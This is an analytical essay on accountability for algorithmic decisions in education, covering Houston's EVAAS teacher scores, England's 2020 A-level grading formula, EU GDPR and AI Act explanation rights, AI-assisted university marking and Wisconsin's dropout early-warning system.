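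Replication matters because it lets someone other than the institution find a mistake. Giving every teacher every student's records would raise serious privacy problems, and few teachers could run the model. But an independent expert with confidential access to the data and code could check a score on a teacher's behalf, which would help if the district had to act on the result. Publishing a formula is not enough by itself, as England found when it used one to set exam grades in 2020.

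Even if teachers could replicate their scores, they would learn only whether the scores were accurate, not whether they measured good teaching. Smith defined an accurate score as one that SAS had calculated correctly, from the right data, by its own method.

### Does the complexity make the scores better?

SAS disputes that its method is secret. In *Topics in PVAAS Reporting for Pennsylvania* (2023), which covers that state's version of EVAAS, it says that the method has been in the open literature for almost 20 years and that outside experts have replicated the models. This can be true even though Houston teachers could not check their scores. A statistician can build the same kind of model from published equations, but reproducing one teacher's score requires the exact data, code and decision rules.

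SAS also argues that the complexity is necessary because simpler calculations often penalise teachers whose students have a history of low achievement, and handle missing scores poorly. It reports a correlation of −0.001 between teachers' indexes and their share of economically disadvantaged students for seventh-grade maths in Pennsylvania in 2023. This is good evidence that the scores did not systematically favour teachers of better-off students in that subject and grade, but it cannot show whether any particular teacher's score was right. *Methodological Concerns About the Education Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS)*, a study of more than 1,700 Houston teachers, found that EVAAS was about as reliable as other value-added models and possibly more biased.

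SAS and the district say teachers can use the reports without understanding the calculations. SAS compares the reports to weather forecasts, and the district compared them to an iPhone. This is reasonable when a teacher is deciding which students need extra help, but it is a poor answer when she faces dismissal. Anyone can check a forecast against the next day's weather, but a teacher has no separate record of her true effect with which to check her score.

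The scores can also change a lot from year to year. The National Education Policy Center published the scores of one teacher whom Houston had dismissed partly because of them. Between 2006–07 and 2007–08, her maths score rose from −2.0 to +0.7 and her science score fell from +2.4 to −3.5. A critic of the system chose this case, so it does not show how common such swings are.

Houston ISD accepted that single-year scores could change sharply from year to year, but argued that three-year estimates were more consistent. It cited evidence from another state that about half of the teachers rated ineffective over three years would still be rated ineffective three years later. A low rating therefore helps predict later ratings, because far fewer than half of all teachers receive one, but a district that dismissed everyone with a low rating would also lose many teachers who would later have scored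 better. SAS suggests that such teachers may improve. Some of the change could also be chance, since unusually bad results tend to be followed by results closer to the average.

SAS adds that fewer than 1% of Pennsylvania teachers dropped from the highest category to the lowest on their combined scores between 2022 and 2023. That rules out frequent extreme drops, but not smaller moves across the cutoff that mattered in Houston.

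### Where value-added scores are still used

Education Week (2019) reported that the number of states requiring student growth data in teacher evaluations rose from 15 in 2009 to 43 in 2015, then fell to 34 in 2019. The National Council on Teacher Quality, which supports such measures, reports in *Teacher Evaluation* that 21 states and Washington, D.C., have no such requirement, based on data from 2021 and 2022. Both counts cover requirements to use simpler growth measures as well as value-added scores. Mills (2025) found in *Student Growth Models* that every state tracks student growth in some form, but only some use it to evaluate teachers.

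Tennessee still uses its own version of EVAAS. The Tennessee Department of Education's *Teacher Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that growth makes up 35% of the evaluation for teachers with individual growth scores, and that evaluations must factor into decisions about tenure, pay and termination. The correlation between growth scores and classroom observation ratings is about 0.3, which the department calls "somewhat strong". At that correlation, one measure accounts for only about 9% (0.3 squared) of the variation in the other.

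The department also cites research that found student achievement improved more after the state's 2011 reforms than it otherwise would have. In 2025, 86% of teachers said the evaluation process was fair to them, compared with fewer than half in 2012. Both findings concern the whole system, including observations and feedback, so they provide little evidence about the growth scores.

Texas districts may still use value-added measures to appraise teachers, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Update on Teacher Evaluations in Texas*. As part of a scheme that gives highly rated teachers extra pay, the state also compares districts' own ratings of teachers with results from growth models, which SAS describes in *Statistical Models and Business Rules* (2024). Utah uses EVAAS for merit awards, according to SAS's *Methodology Overview*.

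The Houston ruling may do little to help teachers who lose extra pay because of a score. It was based on the Houston teachers' property interest in keeping their jobs, and Smith noted that a federal court in Tennessee had found no property interest in bonuses.

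## Why England withdrew a published formula for exam grades

On 13 August 2020, students in England received A-level grades that a formula had largely determined. The exams regulator, Ofqual, published the formula the same day, whereas Houston's scoring was secret. Four days later, Ofqual withdrew the grades.

Students usually take A levels at 18, and universities use the results to decide whom to admit. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. In March 2020, the government cancelled that year's exams because of the pandemic and told Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to earlier years.

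### From a ranking to a grade

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report of more than 300 pages, describes the full method. Teachers gave each student the grade they thought the student would most likely have achieved, then ranked everyone taking the subject at their school. Ofqual trusted the rankings more than the grades. In earlier research, about a third of teachers' estimates were too high and a sixth were too low. But the correlation between estimates and actual results was between 0.76 and 0.85, so teachers usually put students in roughly the right order.

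For larger classes, exam boards therefore used only the ranking. They predicted how many of each grade a school should get and gave them out from the top of the ranking down. The predicted share of a class reaching grade k or above was

P_k = c_k + r(q_k − p_k)

Here c_k is the share of the school's own students who reached that grade in the subject over the previous three years. The term q_k is the share of this year's class who would reach it if they did as well as students nationally with similar results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16. The term p_k is the same figure for the school's past students, so a class with better GCSEs than its predecessors gets a higher prediction. The factor r is the proportion of past or current students with a GCSE record, whichever is lower, so this adjustment shrinks when records are missing.

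### A strong student at a school with weak results

Suppose 20 students take a subject at a school where 60 took it in the previous three years, and none of the 60 got above a B. Students nationally are divided into ten equal groups by GCSE results, and all 60 were in the seventh group from the top. So are 19 of this year's students, but the other is in the top group. Her teachers rank her first and give her an A*. Everyone has a GCSE record, so r is 1.

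In Ofqual's example figures, 36.1% of students in the top group get an A*, compared with 0.1% in the seventh. One such student in a class of 20 therefore raises the predicted share of A* grades by (36.1 − 0.1) / 20, or 1.8 percentage points. The same calculation for each grade gives these results:

| Grade | Past students | Predicted share at this grade or above | Teachers' grades | Calculated grades |
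|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 1.8% | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 3.8% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 14.2% | 3 | 2 |
| C | 18 | 43.1% | 7 | 6 |
| D | 21 | 76.5% | 6 | 6 |
| E | 12 | 95.3% | 3 | 4 |
| U | 3 | 100% | 0 | 1 |

The prediction of 1.8% amounts to 0.36 of a student, which rounds to zero, so nobody gets an A*. The prediction for A or above amounts to 0.77 of a student, which rounds to one, so only the top student gets an A. Seven of the 20 students get one grade below their teachers' estimate. The student ranked last fails because three of the past 60 failed, although the teachers expected everyone to pass.

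If just one of those 60 had got an A*, the prediction would have risen to 3.5%, or 0.69 of a student, and the top student would have kept her A*. If the exam boards had been unable to find her GCSE record, she would have got a B. A counterfactual explanation of her grade could be accurate but useless to her, because it would depend on changing somebody else's exam result from at least a year earlier.

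Finally, the boards placed all students on an artificial scale with 100 marks for each grade, then moved the grade boundaries nationally to bring overall results close to the national prediction. The top student was at 566, where an A began at 500 and an A* at 600, so a small shift in the boundaries would not have changed her grade.

Similar cases occurred in practice. Ofqual's *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, a later review of unusual students, describes a class of 12 whose top student went from an A* to a B. The teachers had been only slightly generous in grading the rest of the class, and Ofqual thought the top student might have been disadvantaged. In another class, the top student dropped from an A* to an A, while a classmate whose teachers had predicted a B was raised to an A.

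Ofqual had tried to find such students before results day. It searched for students with unusually good GCSE results, then for those with unusually high teachers' grades. The first search flagged 0.4% of entries and the second 0.3%, but only about a quarter of the entries flagged by the first were also flagged by the second. Even after inspecting individual cases, Ofqual often could not tell whether the formula had treated a student unfairly.

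### Why small classes kept their teachers' grades

A few past results are a poor guide to what a small class will achieve, so the boards gave more weight to teachers' grades when numbers were low. They measured size by the harmonic mean of the number of current students, n, and past students, m:

H = 2nm / (n + m)

If H was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, only the statistical prediction counted. Between those values, teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − H) / 10. The invented class had an H of 30, so its teachers' grades had no weight. If a subject attracted the same number of students every year, a class of three would have received its teachers' grades, but the prediction alone would have set the grades for a class of ten. Students also received their teachers' grades if their school had no past results in the subject.

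Teachers' grades were generous on average, so this rule favoured small classes, as Ofqual knew it would. Ofqual chose not to lower everyone else's grades to keep the national total steady, because it thought this would penalise students in large classes. But those students might still compete for university places with students who had benefited from the leniency.

The effect is clearest when subjects are compared:

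| Subject | Schools with classes small enough to keep teachers' grades | Results at A or above, compared with prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9% | +0.4 points |
| Psychology | 8% | +0.5 points |
| Music | 69% | +17.5 points |
| German | 70% | +15.8 points |
| Latin | 72% | +19.7 points |

### Who lost and who gained

Across 718,276 A-level entries, the formula left 58.7% of teachers' grades unchanged, lowered 39.1% and raised about 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but 3.5% of entries fell by two or more grades.

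The share of entries awarded an A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019 at independent (fee-paying) schools, by 2.0 points at comprehensives (state schools that do not select by ability), and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Independent schools started from a much higher share, 43.9% against 19.8% at comprehensives, so in proportion both rose by about a tenth. At grade C or above, comprehensives gained slightly more than independent schools. The larger rise in top grades at independent schools therefore does not by itself show that the formula favoured them, though their small classes are a plausible reason why it might have. The colleges' small gains fit that explanation better, if their classes were usually large, but the figures do not separate the effect of class size from changes in who took the exams.

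The figures on students' backgrounds are also open to more than one reading. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides students into three groups by the deprivation of the area they live in. These are the shares with a C or above:

| Students | 2019 results | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived third | 72.6% | 85.0% | 74.6% |
| Middle third | 77.2% | 87.7% | 78.2% |
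| Least deprived third | 80.3% | 89.3% | 81.0% |

The formula took 10.4 points from the most deprived third and 8.3 from the least deprived. The education press reported this gap, for example in Schools Week's *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020). At A*, however, the least deprived students lost more, 5.9 points against 4.2. Ofqual also cautioned that teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged students more, and that there is less room to overestimate students with higher results.

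The formula left a wider gap between richer and poorer students than teachers' grades would have, but a slightly narrower one than the year before. The gap between the top and bottom rows was 7.7 points in 2019 and 6.4 with calculated grades. It would have been 4.3 with teachers' grades, so the formula undid much of the narrowing they would have brought.

Ofqual checked for bias by comparing results with those of 2018 and 2019, broken down by gender, ethnicity, language, special educational needs, eligibility for free school meals and deprivation. The comparison covered 30 subjects, not including mathematics. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) quotes Ofqual's conclusion that there was "simply no evidence of systematic bias". The comparison is reasonable evidence that the formula did not add to existing gaps between groups, but it is little help in judging whether those gaps were fair. Nobody could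 test whether error rates were equal across groups, because nobody knows what grades the students would have earned in the exams.

### The case for adjusting teachers' grades

Ofqual had good reasons for not simply accepting teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised the share of entries at A or above from 25.2% to 37.7% in one year, compared with a change of about one percentage point the year before. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would perform on a good day. The grades would have been less useful to universities and employers, and unfair to students from other years who were competing with that year's students.

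Schools had also used different methods. Some gave teachers the school's past results as a starting point or adjusted the estimates afterwards to match those results, while others did neither. Accepting the estimates would have favoured students at generous schools over those at careful ones. With schools closed, Ofqual had no time to train thousands of them to apply the same standard.

Ofqual could instead have predicted each student's grade from their own GCSEs, which would have helped the strong student in the invented class. It rejected this because GCSE results correlate with A-level results at only 0.57 to 0.71, and because using GCSEs this way would have overruled teachers' rankings. Ofqual also considered giving credit to schools whose results were improving, but found that few improved consistently. In a study of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools had beaten the national trend two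 years running.

Ofqual tested the formula on 2019 data, leaving out classes of fewer than ten students. In 51 of 55 subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result, which Ofqual described as broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. But the test assumed that teachers' rankings were correct, and a student can lose a university place because of a one-grade difference.

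### Explaining a grade and justifying it

Ofqual released a short film and a factsheet outlining the method before results day. Its *Letter to heads of centre summer 2020 results* (2020) told schools that Ofqual was withholding the precise details because some schools might otherwise work out their results early. People could still see from the outline that strong students at schools with weak past results were at risk, and this was often discussed publicly before the grades came out. Ofqual later called these concerns "well founded".

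The technical report then allowed much closer scrutiny. It set out the small-class advantage openly, and journalists used its figures on deprivation the day they appeared. Readers could also check the arithmetic, which nobody outside SAS could do for a Houston teacher's score. In Ofqual's worked example, the share of past students with an A or above is given as 19.1% in the first step but 19.7% in a later one. The error does not change how many students get each grade.

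Publishing the formula explained how the grades were calculated, but it didn't justify calculating them that way. The top student in the invented class could follow every step of the calculation and still object that other people's results were no reason to lower her grade.

The size of the formula's changes to teachers' estimates does not explain the anger. Ofqual cites a 2005 study by Dhillon of 60,824 A-level results, in which 8.8% were at least two grades away from the teachers' estimate. About 3.5% of the 2020 formula's grades were that far away. The comparison is rough, because some schools had already adjusted their 2020 estimates to fit past results, but it suggests that students accept larger disappointments from exams than from a formula. Ofqual's explanation was that students in 2020 had not had the chance to show what they knew.

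In the spring consultation, 89% of respondents agreed with the aims of the method and 54% agreed with giving past results more weight than teachers' grades, but those who agreed did not yet know how the method would affect particular students.

Individual students also had little to base an appeal on. In a normal year they can ask for a review of the marking, but in 2020 there was no exam script to review. Ofqual had promised not to change schools' rankings. An appeal could argue that the formula was unreliable for a particular student or group, but this required statistics and other evidence that the school was much more likely to have than the student. Otherwise, students could sit the exam in the autumn.

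On 17 August, Ofqual told exam boards to give each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021) reports that about 68% of candidates had at least one A level upgraded. Ofqual apologised for the distress it had caused and acknowledged that the public had no confidence in the calculated grades.

In later reviews, Ofqual continued to defend the grades as fair between groups. *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020) compares teachers' grades, calculated grades and final grades with results from the two previous years. *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) repeats the finding that neither the calculated nor the final grades were systematically biased against disadvantaged students or those with protected characteristics. In 2021 Ofqual again concluded that students from poorer families had been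 treated fairly. However, Ofqual had designed the formula itself, and its reviews mainly address groups, whereas much of the public's objection concerned individuals.

The reversal brought back the problems that the formula was meant to solve. Since nobody could receive less than their teacher's grade, at least 37.7% of entries must have received an A or A*. The change helped students whose schools had estimated generously, but not those whose schools had been strict.

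## What European law requires to be explained

In 2020 a student in England could read how the grading formula worked, but she had to work out for herself how it had affected her grade. European Union law focuses on explaining individual decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to an explanation of certain automated decisions about them, and in 2025 the EU's highest court specified what that explanation must contain. The EU's AI Act adds a second right to an explanation, which also covers some decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system.

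### A refused phone contract

The 2025 case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, describes CK's credit score as good, but *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025), by the law firm CMS, describes it as negative. CK wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment.

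Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the result. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given CK this information nor adequately explained why it could not. The ruling did not specify what the company had to disclose, so when CK asked a Vienna court to enforce it, that court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

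According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her personal data it used and how. The Court reasoned that the right exists to let people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding them.

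The Court also ruled that a company cannot simply hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Houston ruling instead depended on whether teachers could recalculate their scores. With the explanation the Court described, CK could notice a debt that was not hers, but probably not an error in the arithmetic.

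The Court also suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells a person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, could be appropriate. Lawyers read this differently. CMS thinks such information could be sufficient in credit scoring, while the blog post treats it as something the company must always provide. The press release's wording supports a more modest reading, that a counterfactual is one suitable way to make an explanation understandable.

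Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its logic was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that wants to withhold information on this ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. CMS notes that it is still unclear how much a company must show the authority and what safeguards will protect the secret there. CK may never see the protected details, so the arrangement works only if the authority has the time and expertise to examine a scoring model.

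### Two letters to a rejected applicant

Suppose the university in the earlier example decides applications automatically, and the applicant who scored 68 when she needed 70 asks why she did not get in. The university could reply:

> Our admissions model computes s = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.2x₃ and makes an offer when s ≥ 70. For your application, s = 68.

This letter would fail even though everything in it is true and the formula is complete, because the applicant cannot tell what x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for or which figures the university entered for her. If she had scored 77 on the test and someone had typed 70, the mistake would have lost her a place and she would have no way to notice it.

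A second letter would plausibly pass:

> A computer program decided your application, and no member of staff reviewed the decision. The program used your school grades (78 out of 100), your admission test result (70 out of 100) and your school's record (40), the percentage of its former pupils who finished a degree. Grades make up half the score, the test 30% and the school's record 20%. You scored 68 and needed 70. You would have received an offer with grades of 82, a test result of 77 or a school record of 50, if the other two figures had stayed the same. If any figure is wrong, or you want a member of staff to reconsider the decision, you can write to the admissions office.

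The applicant now knows which data the program used, how much each item counted and how far each would have had to change to alter the decision. She can correct a wrong figure. She can also object to losing points because of her school, which is probably her best argument. This letter contains the same formula as the first one, but in words and with her own figures, so the Court's objection to complex formulas is unlikely to be a problem for a university with a short one.

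A letter that mentioned only the grades of 82 would be riskier. It might be enough on CMS's reading, but it would leave out her school, and the Court requires that she understand which of her data the university used. The university would have a weak defence if it replied that the school's record is data about the school, since the program used that record only because she went there, which is a fact about her.

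The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The university could not send a letter blaming a weak personal statement that the program never read. If the university used a neural network, it could still offer true counterfactuals, but it would find it harder to describe how the network used her data. It would need a post-hoc explanation, and the ruling does not specify how accurate that explanation must be.

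### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR right depends on the decision being automated. CJEU (2023) had already interpreted that requirement broadly in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders use. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, the Court treated the score itself as the decision because it played a "determining role" in the outcome. By the same logic, if an admissions officer rejects everyone who scores below 70, the score counts as the decision, even though she signs the letters. If she reads each file and admits some applicants who score 68, the university can argue that Article 22 does not apply. The SCHUFA case involved a separate agency, so it is less certain how the test works when one institution both calculates the score and makes the decision.

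Article 86 of the AI Act goes further (European Commission, *Article 86*). It applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation, which the Act calls the deployer, must then give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

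The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for the Austrian social ministry, set out four in education:

- deciding who gets into a school, university or training course, or which one they go to
- evaluating what students have learned, including when the results steer their further learning
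- assessing what level of education someone should receive or have access to
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers automated admissions, essay marking and exam surveillance. The list does not name dropout warnings, so whether they count as high-risk probably depends on whether the school uses them to evaluate students or steer their learning.

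| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including scores that play a determining role | Those based on a system's output, even if a person decides |
| Systems covered | Any automated processing of personal data | AI systems on the high-risk list, except those for critical infrastructure |
| Who must explain | Whoever is responsible for processing the data | The organisation using the system |
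| What they must explain | Which personal data they used, and how | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant rejected by a program without human involvement would mainly rely on the GDPR. The GDPR also covers simple formulas, including rules that people wrote by hand, such as the Dutch points table, which may fall outside Article 86 because they may not count as AI systems.

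The amount of influence a system must have before Article 86 applies is open to dispute. The Act's preamble refers to decisions that rest mainly on a system's output, which could exclude decisions by an officer who treats the score as one consideration among several. Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a broader reading that covers any use capable of substantially influencing the result, arguing that lawmakers must have meant to add something to the GDPR. Their argument is reasonable, although Wendehorst had earlier recommended a right of this kind and so is not neutral.

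The Act also exempts systems on the list that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and do not materially influence decisions, unless they profile people. A company might therefore market a marking tool as an aid for drafting comments. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that students would have no right under Article 86 if the system were exempt from the start. But a university that used a high-risk system could not avoid explaining a decision by claiming it had used the system only in a minor way.

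### When the duties apply

Most of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment a few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), had postponed many of the duties that matter in education. It moved the main requirements for the listed high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponed requirements include the duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system in decisions about them, so until then students may not know that such a system is being used.

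Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not change it. The law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that duties the amendment does not specifically address keep their original dates. On that view, the right to an explanation has formally applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 86 probably offers a rejected applicant very little in practice before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* omits Article 86, so it does not settle how much the article offers before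 December 2027.

The exemption for existing systems could matter for years. Suppose a university starts using an admissions system in early 2027 and never changes it significantly. Its applicants might have no right under Article 86 until August 2030 if the university counts as a public authority, and might never have one if it is private. The GDPR right already applies, although the EU is also considering changes to that law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the European Parliament and the member states were still negotiating them in the summer of 2026.

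### When a lecturer confirms a machine's mark

For now, the main gap is decisions that a person formally makes on a system's advice. In marking, for example, a university can use AI to propose a grade and have an academic approve it. British universities are outside the EU, but they face the same question under their own complaints rules.

In England and Wales, students can take complaints about their university to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars it from considering matters of academic judgement, meaning questions on which an academic expert's opinion is essential. A student therefore cannot complain that her essay deserved 65 instead of 58. Jim Dickinson argues in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, 2026) that she can still ask whether an expert formed a view of her essay at all, since that is a question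 of fact. If AI produced the mark and nobody properly reconsidered it, the university could lose the Act's protection.

In a related case that the adjudicator published in July 2025, an MBA student alleged that AI had written the feedback on their dissertation. The university denied it, and the adjudicator accepted that the marker's account of marking the work deserved more weight than an AI detection tool's result. Dickinson expects such accounts to become less decisive once AI is officially part of marking. The marker would then have to explain what they did with the mark the AI proposed, and a student would need records of the process to challenge that explanation.

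Universities usually answer that an academic checks every mark. In a working paper from January 2026, which Dickinson quotes, Ofqual warned that people who review AI marks may anchor on them or approve them uncritically. It suggested having the person and the AI mark separately to avoid anchoring. It also observed that AI saves no work if someone properly reviews every answer. Universities that adopt AI marking to save time therefore have a reason to keep the review short, which makes it harder to defend as academic judgement.

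An experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece gives some support to the worry about deference. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark of five out of ten, which the researchers attributed to either a colleague or AI. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from AI corrected it less, and their final marks were 22% further from the right one than those of teachers who thought it came from a colleague. When the mark was too high, its supposed source made no difference. The comparison measures only the extra deference to AI, since a colleague's mark may influence teachers too. It does not show that AI marking is less accurate overall than marking by people, who often disagree with one another.

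Australian universities have different rules on using AI in marking. Biranchi Poudyal of Charles Darwin University compares two universities' rules in *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (Internet Policy Review, November 2026). The University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work if they review its output and remain responsible for the academic judgement. The University of Sydney bans AI-generated marks in assessments that count towards a grade, but allows approved tools for feedback and practice work. Sydney's rule is easier for a student to check, because she needs to find out only whether AI produced her mark rather than, as at Melbourne, how carefully someone reviewed its output.

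Poudyal also shows how a university could cross the line without deciding to. In his example, a university approves a tool for drafting feedback. A later update lets the tool propose grades and give reasons for them, and the lecturer clicks "Confirm". Poudyal wants universities to repeat their academic approval after such a change.

In the EU, that click might not be enough to take the grade outside the GDPR. Wendehorst and Dorffner note that the person reviewing the system's proposal must have the training and authority to depart from it. A lecturer has both, so a student would have to show that the proposed grade still played the determining role, perhaps because lecturers confirmed nearly every grade within seconds. Even a very high rate of agreement would not prove this, because lecturers would also often agree with a tool that marked well. Article 86 should eventually make this easier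 to show, since the university would have to explain the tool's role even if the lecturer made the final decision.

### Individual rights and audits

Critics of a right to explanation say it leaves the work of challenging a decision to the person with the least time, money and information. The Vienna court referred CK's case to the CJEU in February 2022 and waited three years for the ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which only interpreted the law and left the Vienna court to decide the dispute. Few people would persist that long over 10 euros a month, and a rejected university applicant would probably have finished a degree elsewhere by then.

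A deeper part of the objection is that a person can receive a perfect explanation of her own case and learn nothing about how the system treats others. Poudyal cites a study in which seven tools for detecting AI-written text wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. The study is too old to show how well current tools work, but it illustrates the problem. A non-native speaker whose essay was flagged might learn that her sentences were unusually simple and predictable, but this would not tell her that the tool flagged most writers like her. Dutch students had the same problem with DUO's rule.

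Defenders of individual explanations can reply that audits serve a different purpose. The Austrian social ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) describes an explanation as often the prerequisite for claiming compensation or going to court. An applicant would not learn from an audit of the whole system that someone had entered her test result wrongly. One person's case can also help many others, because the CJEU's interpretation binds courts throughout the EU. Companies can therefore no longer rely on a rule like Austria's to refuse every request that involves a trade secret.

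The 2026 amendment also makes audits easier. Organisations that use AI systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. They must also keep other parties from accessing it, which could make it harder to bring in outside auditors. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain documentation about a system through the authorities that supervise the AI Act, without waiting for an individual to complain.

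This reply is convincing only if someone carries out the audits. From December 2027, companies that supply high-risk systems will have to look for bias in the data they use to build those systems. The new provision on sensitive data allows a university that uses such a system to process that data to check for bias, but the amendment states that it creates no obligation to check.

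## Whether dropout warnings in Wisconsin led to useful help

A dropout warning is meant to bring a student help, so the main question is whether students do better because their school received one. From 2012 to 2023, the US state of Wisconsin gave schools a prediction of how likely each of their younger students was to finish high school on time. The predictions ranked students well, but there is only weak evidence that they raised graduation rates.

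About 90% of Wisconsin students graduate within the expected four years, but in 2019–20 the rate was 94% for White students and 75% for Black students. The state's Department of Public Instruction wanted to close such gaps. According to *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, by the US technology news outlet The Markup, the department asked in 2011 for $20 million to give to struggling districts. The governor instead cut state school funding by nearly $800 million. The following year the department began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS.

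### What schools saw

The system used more than 40 inputs, which Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) list in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. They include absences, test results, suspensions and changes of school, but also race, gender, disability and whether the family's income is low enough for free or cheaper school lunches. Other inputs describe the student's year group, such as its average test scores and the share of its students who are not White. Each year the department trained new models for each grade on the records of five earlier year groups. The models combined many decision trees, so nobody could follow the calculation by hand.

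The result was a score from 0 to 100, the predicted chance of graduating on time, with a margin of error of about 3 points for most students. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains how the score became a risk level, which schools saw as a colour:

- red (high risk) if the score plus the margin was below 78.5
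- green (low risk) if the score minus the margin was above 78.5
- yellow (moderate risk) in between

A student with a score of 75 and a margin of 3 was therefore red, and one with 77 was yellow. About 11% of students were red and 6% yellow.

Staff also saw a risk rating for each of four "malleable domains": attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results. These ratings did not explain the score, though they look like reasons for it. Most came from fixed cut-offs. A student who had missed more than 20 days got a high risk rating for attendance, however much the absences had affected the score. If a student with good attendance and no suspensions was rated red partly because of his family's income, the four ratings would not have shown this.

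The department recommended that schools look first at students flagged red and combine the score with local knowledge, but it did not require either. Its public fact sheet listed only the four domains as inputs, and The Markup found that its guide for schools never mentioned race, gender or lunch status. One superintendent told The Markup that the state had handed over the data and left her district to figure it out. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for an anti-violence programme that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom, although a low chance of graduating on time is not evidence that a student is violent.

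### Students just either side of the line

Perdomo and colleagues followed about 215,000 students who had received scores in eighth grade, at around age 13. The colours identified groups with very different risks. Nearly 97% of green students, 83% of yellow students and just under 70% of red students graduated on time. The scores underestimated almost every student's chance of graduating on time, but students with higher scores did graduate more often.

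Red and green students differed from the start, so comparing them cannot show whether the warning helped. Perdomo and colleagues instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a threshold. With a margin of 3, a student who scored 75.4 was red and one who scored 75.6 was yellow. Students with such close scores should be nearly identical on average, except that schools had been told to deal with the red ones first. If red students just below the threshold graduated more often than yellow students just above it, the label probably helped.

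The researchers took the 1,888 students within one point of the line, in districts that used the system, and fitted

graduated = α + τR + γ(u − 78.5) + βR(u − 78.5)

Here u is the score plus the margin, and R is 1 for red students and 0 for yellow ones. The terms with γ and β allow graduation to rise gradually with the score on each side of the line, and τ is the sudden jump that remains at the line.

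The estimate of τ was a gain of 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. A gain that large would be valuable, since it is about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But the data are also compatible with no gain, or with slight harm. When the researchers doubled the width of the window, the estimate fell to 2.4 points. The estimate for yellow students compared with green ones was 2.2 points, and its interval also included zero.

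The study was too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit for students labelled red. The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, therefore went too far when it reported that DEWS had no effect on their graduation. The study also measured only the effect of the colour on students near the 78.5 cutoff. The attendance, behaviour and mobility ratings did not change at that cutoff, so the comparison cannot show whether giving staff those details helped.

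### False alarms and race

The Markup found that DEWS was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time, and wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White ones. Yet Perdomo and colleagues found the scores more accurate for students who were not White. Among students with an 80% chance of graduating, scores were around 35 for White students and closer to 60 for others, which was too low by about 45 points for White students and 20 for the others.

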